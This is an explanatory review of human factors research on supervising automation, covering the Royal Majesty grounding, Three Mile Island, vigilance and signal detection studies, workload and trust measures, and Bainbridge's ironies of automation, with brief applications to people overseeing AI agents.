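# How automation changes attention, workload and trust: findings from process control, aviation and driving, and what they mean for supervising AI

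## What supervising automation involves and how its effects are measured

Automation is the transfer of a task, or part of one, from a person to a machine. The person usually stays on as a supervisor. Plant operators, pilots, ships' officers, drivers and, more recently, users of AI systems set the goals, watch the machine work and step in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. Research on how it affects the supervisor goes back to the 1940s. Most of this research belongs to human factors, a field between psychology and engineering that studies how people work with technical systems. The research mainly covers how supervisors divide their attention, how demanding the job is, how far they trust the machine and how they then use it. A shipping accident in 1995 shows why researchers study these separately.

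### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed track, using positions from a satellite (GPS) receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the GPS antenna cable came apart at its connector. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed, without correcting for wind or current. It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and added the letters "DR" and "SOL" to a screen about three inches high.

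The autopilot kept steering as before. The receiver flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read the flag. As another safeguard, the autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate, and a loud alarm would sound if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But both estimates now came from the same compass and speed log, so they matched, and the alarm stayed silent while wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest.

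Nobody noticed the error for more than 34 hours. The officers plotted the position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they copied it from the GPS screen, so the plot repeated the error. A separate radio-navigation receiver, Loran-C, would have shown the discrepancy, but the second officer treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with the ship being many miles off its track by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

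At about 18:45 the chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles from the entrance. Glare kept him from seeing the buoy, but he thought he didn't need to see it because the displays agreed. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported red lights that should not have been visible from the traffic lanes, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The depth alarm, normally set to 3 metres, was set to zero, as it would be in harbour. At 22:25 on 10 June the ship ran onto a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt.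 Repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automation first among the probable causes, followed by poor training, design and procedures, and the second officer's inaction. In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) retold the voyage from the crew's side and objected to this emphasis. They pointed out that the investigators had cited research showing that people generally monitor automation badly, then faulted these officers for doing so. The GPS receiver stood behind a curtain at the back of the bridge, and its mode letters were about one-sixth the size of its position digits. An officer who went there to plot a position would read the digits and could miss the letters. Lützhöft and Dekker distinguish between data that were available and data that someone could in practice observe. This distinction is persuasive for the GPS screen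 but less so for the final two hours, when the second officer also had evidence from a missing buoy and his own lookouts.

### Attention, workload, trust and reliance

Attention allocation is how a person divides looking and thinking among competing tasks and displays. The officers regularly attended to the position digits but not to the mode letters. As a result, they lost situation awareness, which means knowing the current state of the system, what it means and what will happen next. The vigilance decrement is a narrower effect in which people detect fewer rare signals the longer they are on watch. It explains little here, since three officers on four-hour watches missed the letters at the start of their watches as well as at the end.

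Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. A supervisor's workload can be too high and too low at different times on the same day. It was high during the departure, and Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that the bustle on the bridge drowned out the one-second chirp. It was presumably low on the open sea.

Trust is a person's belief that the automation will do what is needed when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the person does with the automation, such as using it, following it or leaving it unchecked. The officers' testimony suggested that they trusted the GPS, thinking it better than any other position instrument on board, and they relied on it when they left the Loran-C unread. Trust and reliance often go together, but people who distrust a machine may still use it because they lack time or an alternative. Calibration is how closely trust or reliance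 matches the automation's actual reliability. After about three years of good service, the officers' trust fitted the GPS's past performance but was much too high for its performance that day.

Automation complacency means checking an automated task less than is warranted, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Automation bias means relying on an automated cue or recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself, as the chief officer did with the buoy. It leads to omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the aid gave no prompt, and commission errors, in which a person acts wrongly by following the aid. A supervisor is out of the loop when they have lost track of the process or are too out of practice to take over.

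### Automation that informs, recommends or acts

The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, defined automation as a device or system that does all or part of what a human operator used to do. What counts as automation therefore changes over time. A car's electric starter replaced the hand crank, for example, but people no longer call it automation.

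The same study reproduced a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, narrows it to a few, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 it acts without asking. It then informs the human every time at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it is programmed to in that case at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human. Automation can therefore inform, recommend or act, and the degree of automation, meaning how much of the task the machine does, rises in that order. The scale barely covers devices that only gather and display information, but a later four-stage model includes them.

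On the Royal Majesty, the receiver provided information and the autopilot acted, and no officer had to approve anything. The receiver's change of mode was nominally level 7, since the receiver signalled it automatically. In practice it was closer to level 8, because after the first second an officer had to walk to the chart table and look for the letters. The autopilot's makers warned in their manual that a navigator might lose interest in "overseeing a faultlessly functioning system", and they proposed automating the supervision as well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described a similar difficulty in 1983.

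### Measuring attention and workload

Eye tracking is the most direct way to study attention allocation. A camera follows the direction of gaze, and researchers measure how often and for how long it rests on each display. Its main weakness is that people can look at something without noticing it. A tracker on the Royal Majesty would have recorded an officer looking at the GPS screen at every hourly plot, even though the officers missed the letters "DR" displayed there. Researchers should therefore pair gaze data with a test of what the person took in, such as a planted failure or a question about the state of the system.

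For workload the usual instrument is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, which NASA researchers published in 1988. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, reviewed how it works and what is wrong with it. After a task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100 in steps of five. In the original procedure they also go through all 15 pairs of the six scales and pick the more relevant of each pair. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight *w*, and with *r* for the ratings the overall score is

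(*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

A mental-demand rating of 80 with the top weight of 5 adds about 27 points to the overall score. Later work found that weighting the ratings improved the measure little, and most researchers are now advised to average the six ratings without weighting them.

The index responds to large differences in demand. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* covers 19 articles on a laboratory simulation in which people do several cockpit-like tasks at once, and gives mean scores of 25.3 for easy versions and 62.8 for hard ones. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than 60. They also cite two samples of people who had nothing to do but wait, yet scored 12.0 and 14.8. The greatest drawback for supervisors is that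 a single score after the event blends long quiet stretches with short peaks, so three idle hours and a two-minute emergency may come out as a moderate load.

Secondary-task tests measure workload without relying on self-report. The person does the main job while also responding to simple signals, and slower or missed responses indicate less spare capacity. In the detection-response test, common in driving research, a small light or vibration comes on every few seconds and the driver presses a button. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, note that such reaction times can change even while performance on the main task holds steady, and that time, unlike a rating, has a true zero. But the extra task adds to the workload, and it interferes with some jobs more than others. A visual signal, for example, disrupts a visual task more than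 a spoken one. The extra task also gives an idle supervisor something to do, which may remove the boredom under study.

Researchers can record physiological signals such as heart rate, electrical activity in the brain (EEG) and skin conductance continuously, without interrupting the work or asking the person questions. But the signals are hard to interpret. Researchers usually take low heart rate variability and strong fast EEG waves as signs of high workload, yet in the simulation studies that Matthews and colleagues reviewed, harder tasks sometimes moved both signals in the opposite direction. In one of their earlier experiments, readings from five physiological sensors were largely independent of one another and of what people reported.

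If workload were a single quantity, different measures of it should rise and fall together, but they often don't. Nor do they track performance closely. Matthews and colleagues found that higher reported workload went with worse performance in only four of ten comparisons on demanding tasks. One response, which they call operational, is to stop looking for a common quantity and use whichever measure predicts an outcome that matters, such as errors. The other is to work out which separate things the measures capture. Until someone does, a claim that automation "reduces workload" depends on the measure used, and a lower questionnaire score does not necessarily mean that the supervisor has more capacity free for an emergency.

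### Measuring trust and reliance

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, counted thirty measures of trust in use, more than half of them questionnaires. The most common is a scale that researchers make up for their own study, often a single question on how much the participant trusts the system. The most common published scale is a twelve-item checklist from 2000 with statements about both trust and distrust. Questionnaires are easy to use and can ask directly about belief, which behaviour shows only indirectly. Their main weakness is that they combine different things under the name "trust": how good the system seems, how trusting the person is by nature, and how willing the person is to depend on the system now. Participants also usually fill them in after a block of trials, during which trust may have risen and fallen several times.

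How much people say they trust a machine can differ from how much they rely on it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes one experiment in which participants' estimates of an aid's reliability diverged from their use of it, and another, on reading comprehension with a chatbot, whose authors wrote of a "trust reliance paradox". Other studies found a strong link between trust and reliance. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reports that the two are generally positively correlated, but that the strength of the correlation varies widely, and that workload and risk are among the influences on whether people use the machine.

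Behaviour is therefore worth recording in its own right, including how often people check the automation, follow its advice, override it or switch it off. Behaviour is what matters for safety, because doubts help catch errors only when people act on them. But it is weak evidence of trust because, as *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out, the same decision to rely on automation can come from high trust in one person and low trust in another. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. Kohn and colleagues describe a paired scale based on the idea that operators hand over a task when they trust the machine more than they trust themselves to do it. The second officer might have neglected the Loran-C because of faith in the GPS, ship's custom or the walk to the chart room, and nobody could have determined which from a log of his actions.

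A fall in skin conductance suggests lower mental load and arousal, and *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that it also goes with higher trust. An experimenter therefore cannot tell from this physiological signal alone whether a participant trusts the machine more or just has less to do.

### How the settings differ

Most of the evidence comes from control rooms, cockpits and cars, which differ from one another and from work with AI agents. AI agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task of many steps, with little or no human input between steps. The car entries below refer to partial driving automation (SAE Level 2), in which the system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road throughout. All entries are rough and describe typical cases.

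| Setting | Operator training | Time available to respond | How often failures occur | How soon an error becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control rooms | Long, often with simulators | Minutes to hours, sometimes seconds | Serious faults rare, minor alarms frequent | Often within minutes; a faulty sensor can hide it for longer |
| Cockpits | Licensed pilots with regular simulator checks | Seconds near the ground, minutes at altitude | Rare | Seconds to minutes; a wrong mode can go unnoticed for longer |
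| Cars | An ordinary licence, usually no training in the system | Seconds or less | Varies with road, weather and system | Usually at once, on the road ahead |
| AI agents | Usually none in supervision | As long as needed if the agent waits for approval; otherwise perhaps none | Varies widely with the task; common on hard ones | From at once to weeks later, or never |

The last column matters for calibration because people adjust their trust to the failures they see. A driver whose car drifts out of its lane finds out within a second or two. On the Royal Majesty, the error grew over successive watches while nothing seemed wrong, so each officer went off duty having seen the GPS apparently work for another watch.

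## Watching for rare events, 1948 to the 1970s

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft missed some of the German submarines that appeared on their screens. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He examined the operators' working conditions and then reproduced their main features in a laboratory (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). He published the results in 1948, and most later research on watching for rare events starts from them.

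### Mackworth's clock test

A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face like the hand of a clock, one step each second. Occasionally it skipped a step, which the observer had to report. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, so the pointer skipped no more than about one step in a hundred. Some people watched for two hours, some for one hour, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them.

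Detections fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. People who rested after the first half-hour recovered fully. In another version, observers also waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for the call lowered their performance overall, but detections rose sharply when it came. Warning observers to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a "danger zone" had no effect.

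In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) add that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline by telling observers how they were doing. In a history of the field, Noyes also lists amphetamines, which helped for a short time. Klein and Feltmate report similar declines in rats and jumping spiders, and caffeine counteracted the decline in both.

### Sensitivity and willingness to say "yes"

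A detection rate alone is ambiguous. A radar operator who reports fewer submarines late in a watch may have become worse at telling an echo from clutter, or may see as well as before but want stronger evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers took up in the early 1960s, distinguishes between these possibilities.

The theory assumes that every event, whether or not it is a signal, leaves an impression of some strength on the observer. Signals leave stronger impressions on average, but the impressions vary, so some harmless events look more like signals than some real signals do. The observer says "yes" whenever an impression is stronger than a certain level, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average impressions of signals and non-signals, measured in standard deviations. Researchers estimate it from the hit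 rate *H* (the share of signals reported) and the false-alarm rate *F* (the share of non-signals reported as signals):

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A common measure of the criterion is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. A higher *c* means the observer demands more evidence.

Suppose an observer first reports 80% of signals and 10% of non-signals, which gives a *d*′ of about 2.1. An hour later, the figures are 60% and 3%. Sensitivity is still about 2.1, but *c* has risen from 0.2 to 0.8, so the observer can still tell signals from non-signals equally well but has become more reluctant to say "yes". If false alarms had stayed at 10% while hits fell to 60%, *d*′ would have dropped to about 1.5, a loss of sensitivity. *Beyond detection rate* criticises vigilance studies that report only hits, because the hit rate is the same in both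 cases.

Researchers disagreed from the start about whether sensitivity or the criterion changes during a watch. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that the criterion became stricter while sensitivity held steady, although detections did not fall in their experiment. The same year, Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity fell when observers watched a steadily moving clock hand for brief pauses. In the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman sorted the published experiments by type of task and offered a way to reconcile the findings. Sensitivity fell only when events came at least once every 2.5 seconds or so and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In his own experiment, people listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Sensitivity fell only in those who heard the faster series and had to notice a slight increase in loudness from one sound to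 another. Hits and false alarms declined together in every group, as they do when people become more cautious.

The dispute reopened in 1995, when a meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found some loss of sensitivity in most of them, including many outside Parasuraman's category. Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this loss could be an artefact. People make almost no false alarms when a task is short and easy. If they then become more cautious, their hits fall but their false alarms can hardly fall, so the formula gives a lower sensitivity. To test this, Thomson and colleagues had people look for the names of four-legged animals and added the names of animals without four legs as lures. When they analysed only the targets and lures, people still became more cautious, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

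Other researchers replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier literature, and Klein and Feltmate also think it is wrong to rule out sensitivity losses altogether. Newer analyses also allow for lapses, moments when the observer is looking away or thinking of something else and would miss any signal, however strong. Hemmerich and colleagues report that one such analysis found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses, but later ones confirmed only the stricter criterion and the increase in lapses.

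Observers may grow more cautious during a watch because they tend to start out expecting more signals than come. As they learn the true rate, they say "yes" less often. Klein and Feltmate describe a reanalysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this explanation.

### Rare targets and inserted test signals

If expectation matters, people should miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, even early in a watch. Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun tested this in 1969. They showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36% across conditions. When these signals were rare, people reported a smaller proportion of them and also raised fewer false alarms, which means their criterion for reporting a signal was stricter. The criterion became stricter still with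 time on watch, especially when signals were rare, but sensitivity did not change.

The low-prevalence effect is the same tendency in visual search. People looking for a target in cluttered pictures miss a larger share of the targets when few pictures contain one. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported the effect in 2005, and later studies found it in professionals as well. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it depends on how rare targets are rather than how long the person has been searching, so it also affects people who have just started.

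The signal detection example above shows why people drift this way. Take 1,000 bags, of which ten contain a banned item. A screener who catches 80% of the banned items and wrongly stops 10% of the harmless bags makes two misses and 99 false alarms. Under the stricter criterion, the screener catches 60% and wrongly stops 3%, which makes four misses and about 30 false alarms. Total errors fall by two-thirds, but misses double. The stricter criterion is better unless a miss is at least 35 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing a bomb obviously is, but almost everything the screener sees from day to day is a false alarm or a harmless bag.

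Airports therefore insert artificial threats into the X-ray images that screeners inspect. This makes targets more common, and if screeners learn whether they caught each one, they also get the feedback that helped Mackworth's observers. Managers can also measure the hit rate, which they could not otherwise calculate because nobody knows how many real threats screeners miss. Planting known errors in AI output for a reviewer to find follows the same logic.

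Inserted threats have limits, however. In the 1969 experiment, more frequent signals raised both hits and false alarms, so airports should expect more needless bag searches along with better detection. The inserted images also need to resemble real threats, because a screener who learned to recognise the artificial ones would score well without getting better at finding a bomb. Airports cannot easily check the benefit directly, since real bombs are far too rare to yield a hit rate.

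### Underload or depletion

Researchers long regarded watching as dull but undemanding. On this view, the decrement comes from underload, in which too little happens, arousal drops and attention drifts. The rival explanation is depletion, in which the constant effort of telling signals from non-signals uses up mental capacity faster than the observer can restore it. Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues (2008) set out the two accounts as alternatives. Underload suggests giving a watchkeeper more to do, while depletion suggests giving them less to do or more rest.

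Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, tested the mindlessness theory, a version of the underload account which holds that monotony makes people respond without thinking. Sixty-four students played factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Every three seconds an image of a part appeared for a fifth of a second, and one part in 20 was faulty. Half the students pressed a key for each faulty part. The others pressed it for each good part and did nothing for a faulty one. Supporters of the theory had designed this second task to encourage automatic responding. If the theory were right, the second group should have found the work less demanding.

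Detections fell in both groups, but more steeply among those who pressed only for faults. Average workload ratings on the NASA Task Load Index were almost identical in the two groups and towards the upper end of the scale. Students who sorted playing cards rated their workload much lower and finished less distressed and more engaged than the inspectors. But they sorted cards for only four minutes, so the length of the task may explain part of the difference. The inspectors' high ratings are still hard to reconcile with the older view that watching is undemanding.

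*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) uses evidence on task types, workload ratings, stress and brain activity to argue against the older view. *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) describes an experiment that used ultrasound to measure the speed of blood flow to the brain while observers judged the length of lines during a 30-minute watch. Blood flow slowed as their detections fell, and it was higher overall in those who had to compare the lines with a remembered standard. Blood flow stayed level in a control group that looked at the same display with no task, so sitting in front of a monotonous screen was not enough to produce the decline.

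These findings are good evidence that watching takes effort. They are weaker evidence that the capacity for effort runs out, because blood flow would presumably also slow in someone who had simply stopped trying. Mackworth's telephone call is hard to explain by depletion, since a short message should not restore an exhausted capacity. Klein and Feltmate describe another experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decrement. Helton and Russell (2015) stress that resource theory concerns specific mental resources for controlling attention, not a general store of willpower. This narrows the claim but does not explain why such brief interruptions help.

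The underload explanation has problems too. If too little stimulation were the only cause, faster tasks should hold people's attention better, but sensitivity declined mainly in fast tasks. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will explain all the results. The psychologist Michael Posner had earlier suggested that fast streams of events tire the specific mental processes that handle them, while slow streams lower general alertness. If so, both explanations could be right, but for different tasks.

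### Whether the decrement appears in real jobs

In typical laboratory watches, 2 to 5% of events are signals, a far higher share than most supervisors see. The observers are often students with little practice and nothing at stake. Researchers need false alarms to estimate sensitivity, but people on watch make few, so some experimenters changed the task by making false alarms more likely or asking for a confidence rating after every event. Harry Jerison, an early vigilance researcher, objected in the 1970s that raising the false-alarm rate might remove what made the task a test of sustained attention.

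Sharpe (2025) takes the opposite view in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, arguing that attention declines rapidly in aviation, healthcare, industrial safety and security, whatever the person's expertise or motivation. Hemmerich and colleagues likewise link attentional failures to rail and air accidents, medical errors and missed threats at security checks. But lapses of attention at work are examples of the vigilance decrement only if they become more common as the watch goes on, and that cannot be determined from an accident report.

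In *Performance, Hemodynamics, and Stress in a Two-Day Vigilance Task*, Smith, Helton and colleagues (2021) had people repeat the same watch on a second day. Their results suggest that practice can improve overall performance and reduce distress without stopping the usual decline during a watch. The participants also became less engaged, which is a concern for jobs that people do for years.

In a 1971 review, Broadbent concluded that detections do not fall with time when a signal stays visible until someone responds. The evidence for a decline is therefore strongest for long, unbroken watches for brief, faint signals, like those the radar operators kept. It is weaker for supervisors who move about, talk to colleagues and have warnings that stay on the screen.

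### Senders's sampling model

Mackworth's observers had a single display, but a pilot or plant operator has many and often misses a signal because they are looking at something else. The psychologist John Senders worked out how often a person would need to look at each instrument. In a report for NASA, *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) treated attention as a single channel that can serve one display at a time. While the observer reads one instrument, they grow less certain about the others, until they need to check one of them.

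The model borrows a theorem from communications engineering. If the fastest component of a signal goes through *W* cycles per second, an observer needs at least 2*W* regular samples per second to reconstruct the signal. With fewer than two looks per cycle, the observer could miss a gauge's pointer rising and falling again. A gauge that changes at up to 0.05 cycles per second (0.05 Hz) takes 20 seconds to complete its fastest cycle, so the observer must look at it at least every 10 seconds.

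The same reasoning gives an estimate of workload. If each look takes *D* seconds, an instrument occupies a share 2*WD* of the observer's time. Senders assumed that *D* grows with the precision required:

*D* = *K* log₂(*A*/*E*) + *C*

where *A* is the typical size of the signal's movements, *E* is the error the observer can tolerate, *K* is the time needed to take in one bit of information, and *C* is a fixed time for moving the eyes and focusing. A designer can add up the shares for a whole panel before anyone builds it. If they come to more than 1, nobody can keep up with every instrument.

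Senders tested the idea on small groups, and *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) summarises the results. In the first experiment, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key when a pointer crossed a limit. The number of times per second they looked at each dial closely followed the line 0.05 + 2.44*W*, not far from the predicted 2*W*. When another group of five watched six dials, their looking rates followed a much flatter line, 0.18 + 0.61*W*. They looked at the slowest dial (0.03 Hz) about three times as often as the theorem required, and at the fastest (0.48 Hz) only half as often.

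Overload alone does not explain the difference, because both panels required the same total of 2.4 looks per second. Senders suggested that people forgot where the slow pointers had been and went back to check. Alternatively, observers may be able to see a pointer's speed as well as its position, which would halve the number of looks needed, but that should have applied to the four dials too.

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students, an eye tracker and seven 90-second videos, and obtained almost the same line as Senders. They also recorded the pointers' positions, which Senders could not match to eye movements with 1960s equipment. The students looked at the dials at irregular intervals. They were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the limit as when it was 45 degrees away, and they were also more likely to look when the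 pointer was moving fast. They looked at the fast dials more often when these were in the middle of the panel. Even so, they responded in time to only about half of the crossings. A later replication, *Expectancy or Salience?* (2023), also found that where people look depends on both how fast a dial changes and how visually prominent it is, and recommends making critical elements stand out.

Senders and colleagues had anticipated part of this, noting that most operators only check whether a reading is within limits and don't need to reconstruct the signal. Such an observer should look again when the risk of an unseen deviation outweighs the effort of looking. Later researchers used this principle to argue that it can be rational to check reliable automation only rarely. Senders and colleagues meant the model for operators near their maximum load. They considered underload harder to analyse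 and, for many practical purposes, less important, but it is common among people who supervise automation.

An operator who follows the 2*W* rule can also miss a brief fault on a gauge that otherwise changes slowly. Suppose a fault shows for 5 seconds at a random moment on a display that the operator checks once a minute. A quick glance will catch it only if it falls within those 5 seconds, so the chance is 5/60, or about 8%. Checking every 10 seconds, as the rule requires for the 0.05 Hz gauge, raises the chance to 50%, and the operator would have to check every 5 seconds to be certain of catching it. If the display instead keeps showing the fault until someone acknowledges it, an operator who looks once a minute and reads the display properly will find every fault, on average 30 seconds after it appears.

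## Control rooms, alarms and the work left to operators, 1970s and 1980s

Operators in power stations and chemical plants once kept temperatures, levels and flows on target by turning valves themselves. An automatic controller measures the quantity, compares it with a target and moves the valve to reduce the difference. By the 1970s, controllers handled routine running in many plants, while operators watched panels and took over for start-ups and faults. As plants automated, they installed many alarms to draw operators' attention to faults. A nuclear control room can have more than 8,000 displays and controls, including over 1,000 alarm tiles (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2023, *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room With Plant Technology*).

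### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply that normally carried its heat away. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* explains that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators thought it meant the valve was shut. According to BTW Media, the leak lasted about two hours and 22 minutes, although the drain pipe was unusually hot and coolant pressure was falling.

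The operators also misjudged how much water the reactor held. The pressure and temperature readings together meant that the water was turning to steam, but no instrument showed this directly. A water-level gauge read high, so the operators thought the system was too full and cut back the emergency cooling. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been fairly minor if they had left the cooling on.

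More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor told the Kemeny Commission that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit at once. Yet an alarm is supposed to mean that the operator needs to do something, as the IChemE Safety Centre's guidance for the chemical industry defines it. The backup water supply's pumps were running, but someone had left a valve closed on each of its two lines. According to the commission's account, quoted in Physics Today, a yellow maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. Eight minutes passed before they opened the valves.

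The commission called the operators' actions the major factor in turning an incident into a serious accident. But it also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room, and concluded that such an accident was "eventually inevitable". Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned that operators elsewhere had wrongly turned off emergency cooling in a similar incident, but no new instructions followed.

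Engineers could have avoided the misleading light by putting a sensor on the valve itself. A light that repeats a command cannot show that the command failed. Similarly, the Royal Majesty's position alarm could not detect an error that both of its inputs shared. An AI agent's message that it has finished a task is equally weak evidence unless something has checked the result.

### Bainbridge's ironies

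Four years after the accident, Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that problems like these follow from the way engineers automate. The five-page paper reports no experiment of its own but draws on research into process plants and flight decks. The evidence behind its claims varies a good deal.

Bainbridge began with the tasks that automation leaves to operators. Designers may automate because they consider operators unreliable, but designers make errors too, and they leave operators whatever they cannot work out how to automate. Operators can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support. Automating the easy parts of the work can also make the difficult parts harder. Bainbridge had no figures on how often designers' errors cause trouble, and said that people who had collected them were reluctant to publish, so this part of the paper is mainly an argument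 about how engineers divide up work. Three Mile Island fits the argument well, because the reactor shut down automatically and the operators had to diagnose a confusing leak.

Monitoring is one of the tasks left to operators. Citing Mackworth's clock test, Bainbridge concluded that nobody can attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. This overstates the modest decline Mackworth found, but she was still right that a plant needs automatic alarms with sound. Someone then has to notice when the alarm system itself fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in, as the Royal Majesty's officers did when they plotted positions from the GPS. Bainbridge also claimed that operators stop monitoring a system properly once it has worked well for a long time, but she cited no data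 for this, and researchers did not test it directly until the 1990s.

If engineers install a computer because it can weigh more information than a person, and do so faster, an operator cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. Bainbridge called verifying such decisions "an impossible task". The argument is strong where the only way to check a decision is to make it again, but weaker where the outcome is easy to see, such as a tank overflowing.

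Controllers can also hide a fault while it develops. Suppose a tank with automatic level control starts to leak. The controller opens the inlet valve a little further, and the level stays on target. As the leak grows, the valve opens more, and an operator who watches the level sees nothing wrong until the valve can open no further and the level starts to fall. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor unusual movements as well as limits, and to "fail obviously".

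Bainbridge based her argument about manual skill on several studies showing that experienced operators move a process to a new setting with few actions and little overshoot, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. She reasoned that an experienced operator who has only monitored for years may perform like a beginner, and would find it hard to tell whether a swing comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. They would also usually be taking over because something had gone wrong, when the job demands more skill than normal. She cited no studies that followed experts as they lost practice. Later researchers tested this loss of skill mostly on pilots. For control rooms, Andersson (2010), in *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems*, analysed it using a field study of automatic turbine control in Swedish nuclear plants. The field study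 included interviews, which can show that operators feel out of practice but not how much worse they have become.

Bainbridge wrote that knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. She reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. This was a prediction in 1983, and testing it would require comparing generations of operators in similar plants.

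Operators also need time to build up a working picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. They learned the results of earlier predictions and decisions as well as the current readings. Someone who must suddenly take over from automation doesn't have this time and acts on minimal information. Bainbridge was describing working habits and had not measured takeover time, but this became one of her most heavily tested claims as researchers studied supervisors who were out of the loop. The time needed depends on the process. A driver has far less to reconstruct than a plant operator but has only seconds to do it.

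Bainbridge recommended different responses depending on how quickly a process can fail. If it can fail within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if engineers cannot make that response reliable, they should not build the plant. For somewhat slower failures, operators can gain time with responses practised heavily on a realistic simulator. If the plant can run safely for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is feasible. To preserve skill, she suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Simulators can replace some of this practice, but they cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so training has to cover general strategies as well as set responses. Plants that rarely need manual intervention may therefore need to spend the most on operator training.

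She also advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Airports avoid this problem when they insert artificial threats, because these make a bag look dangerous without making the scanner look broken. Experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant later measured how failures change trust.

Bainbridge had the most direct evidence on workload, and it was mixed. In one study, computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She concluded that aid is most useful when workload is already high. But people may not accept it then, since an earlier study found that operators let the computer do most of the work when loads were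 light and overrode it more often when loads were heavy.

### Alarm floods and limits on alarm rates

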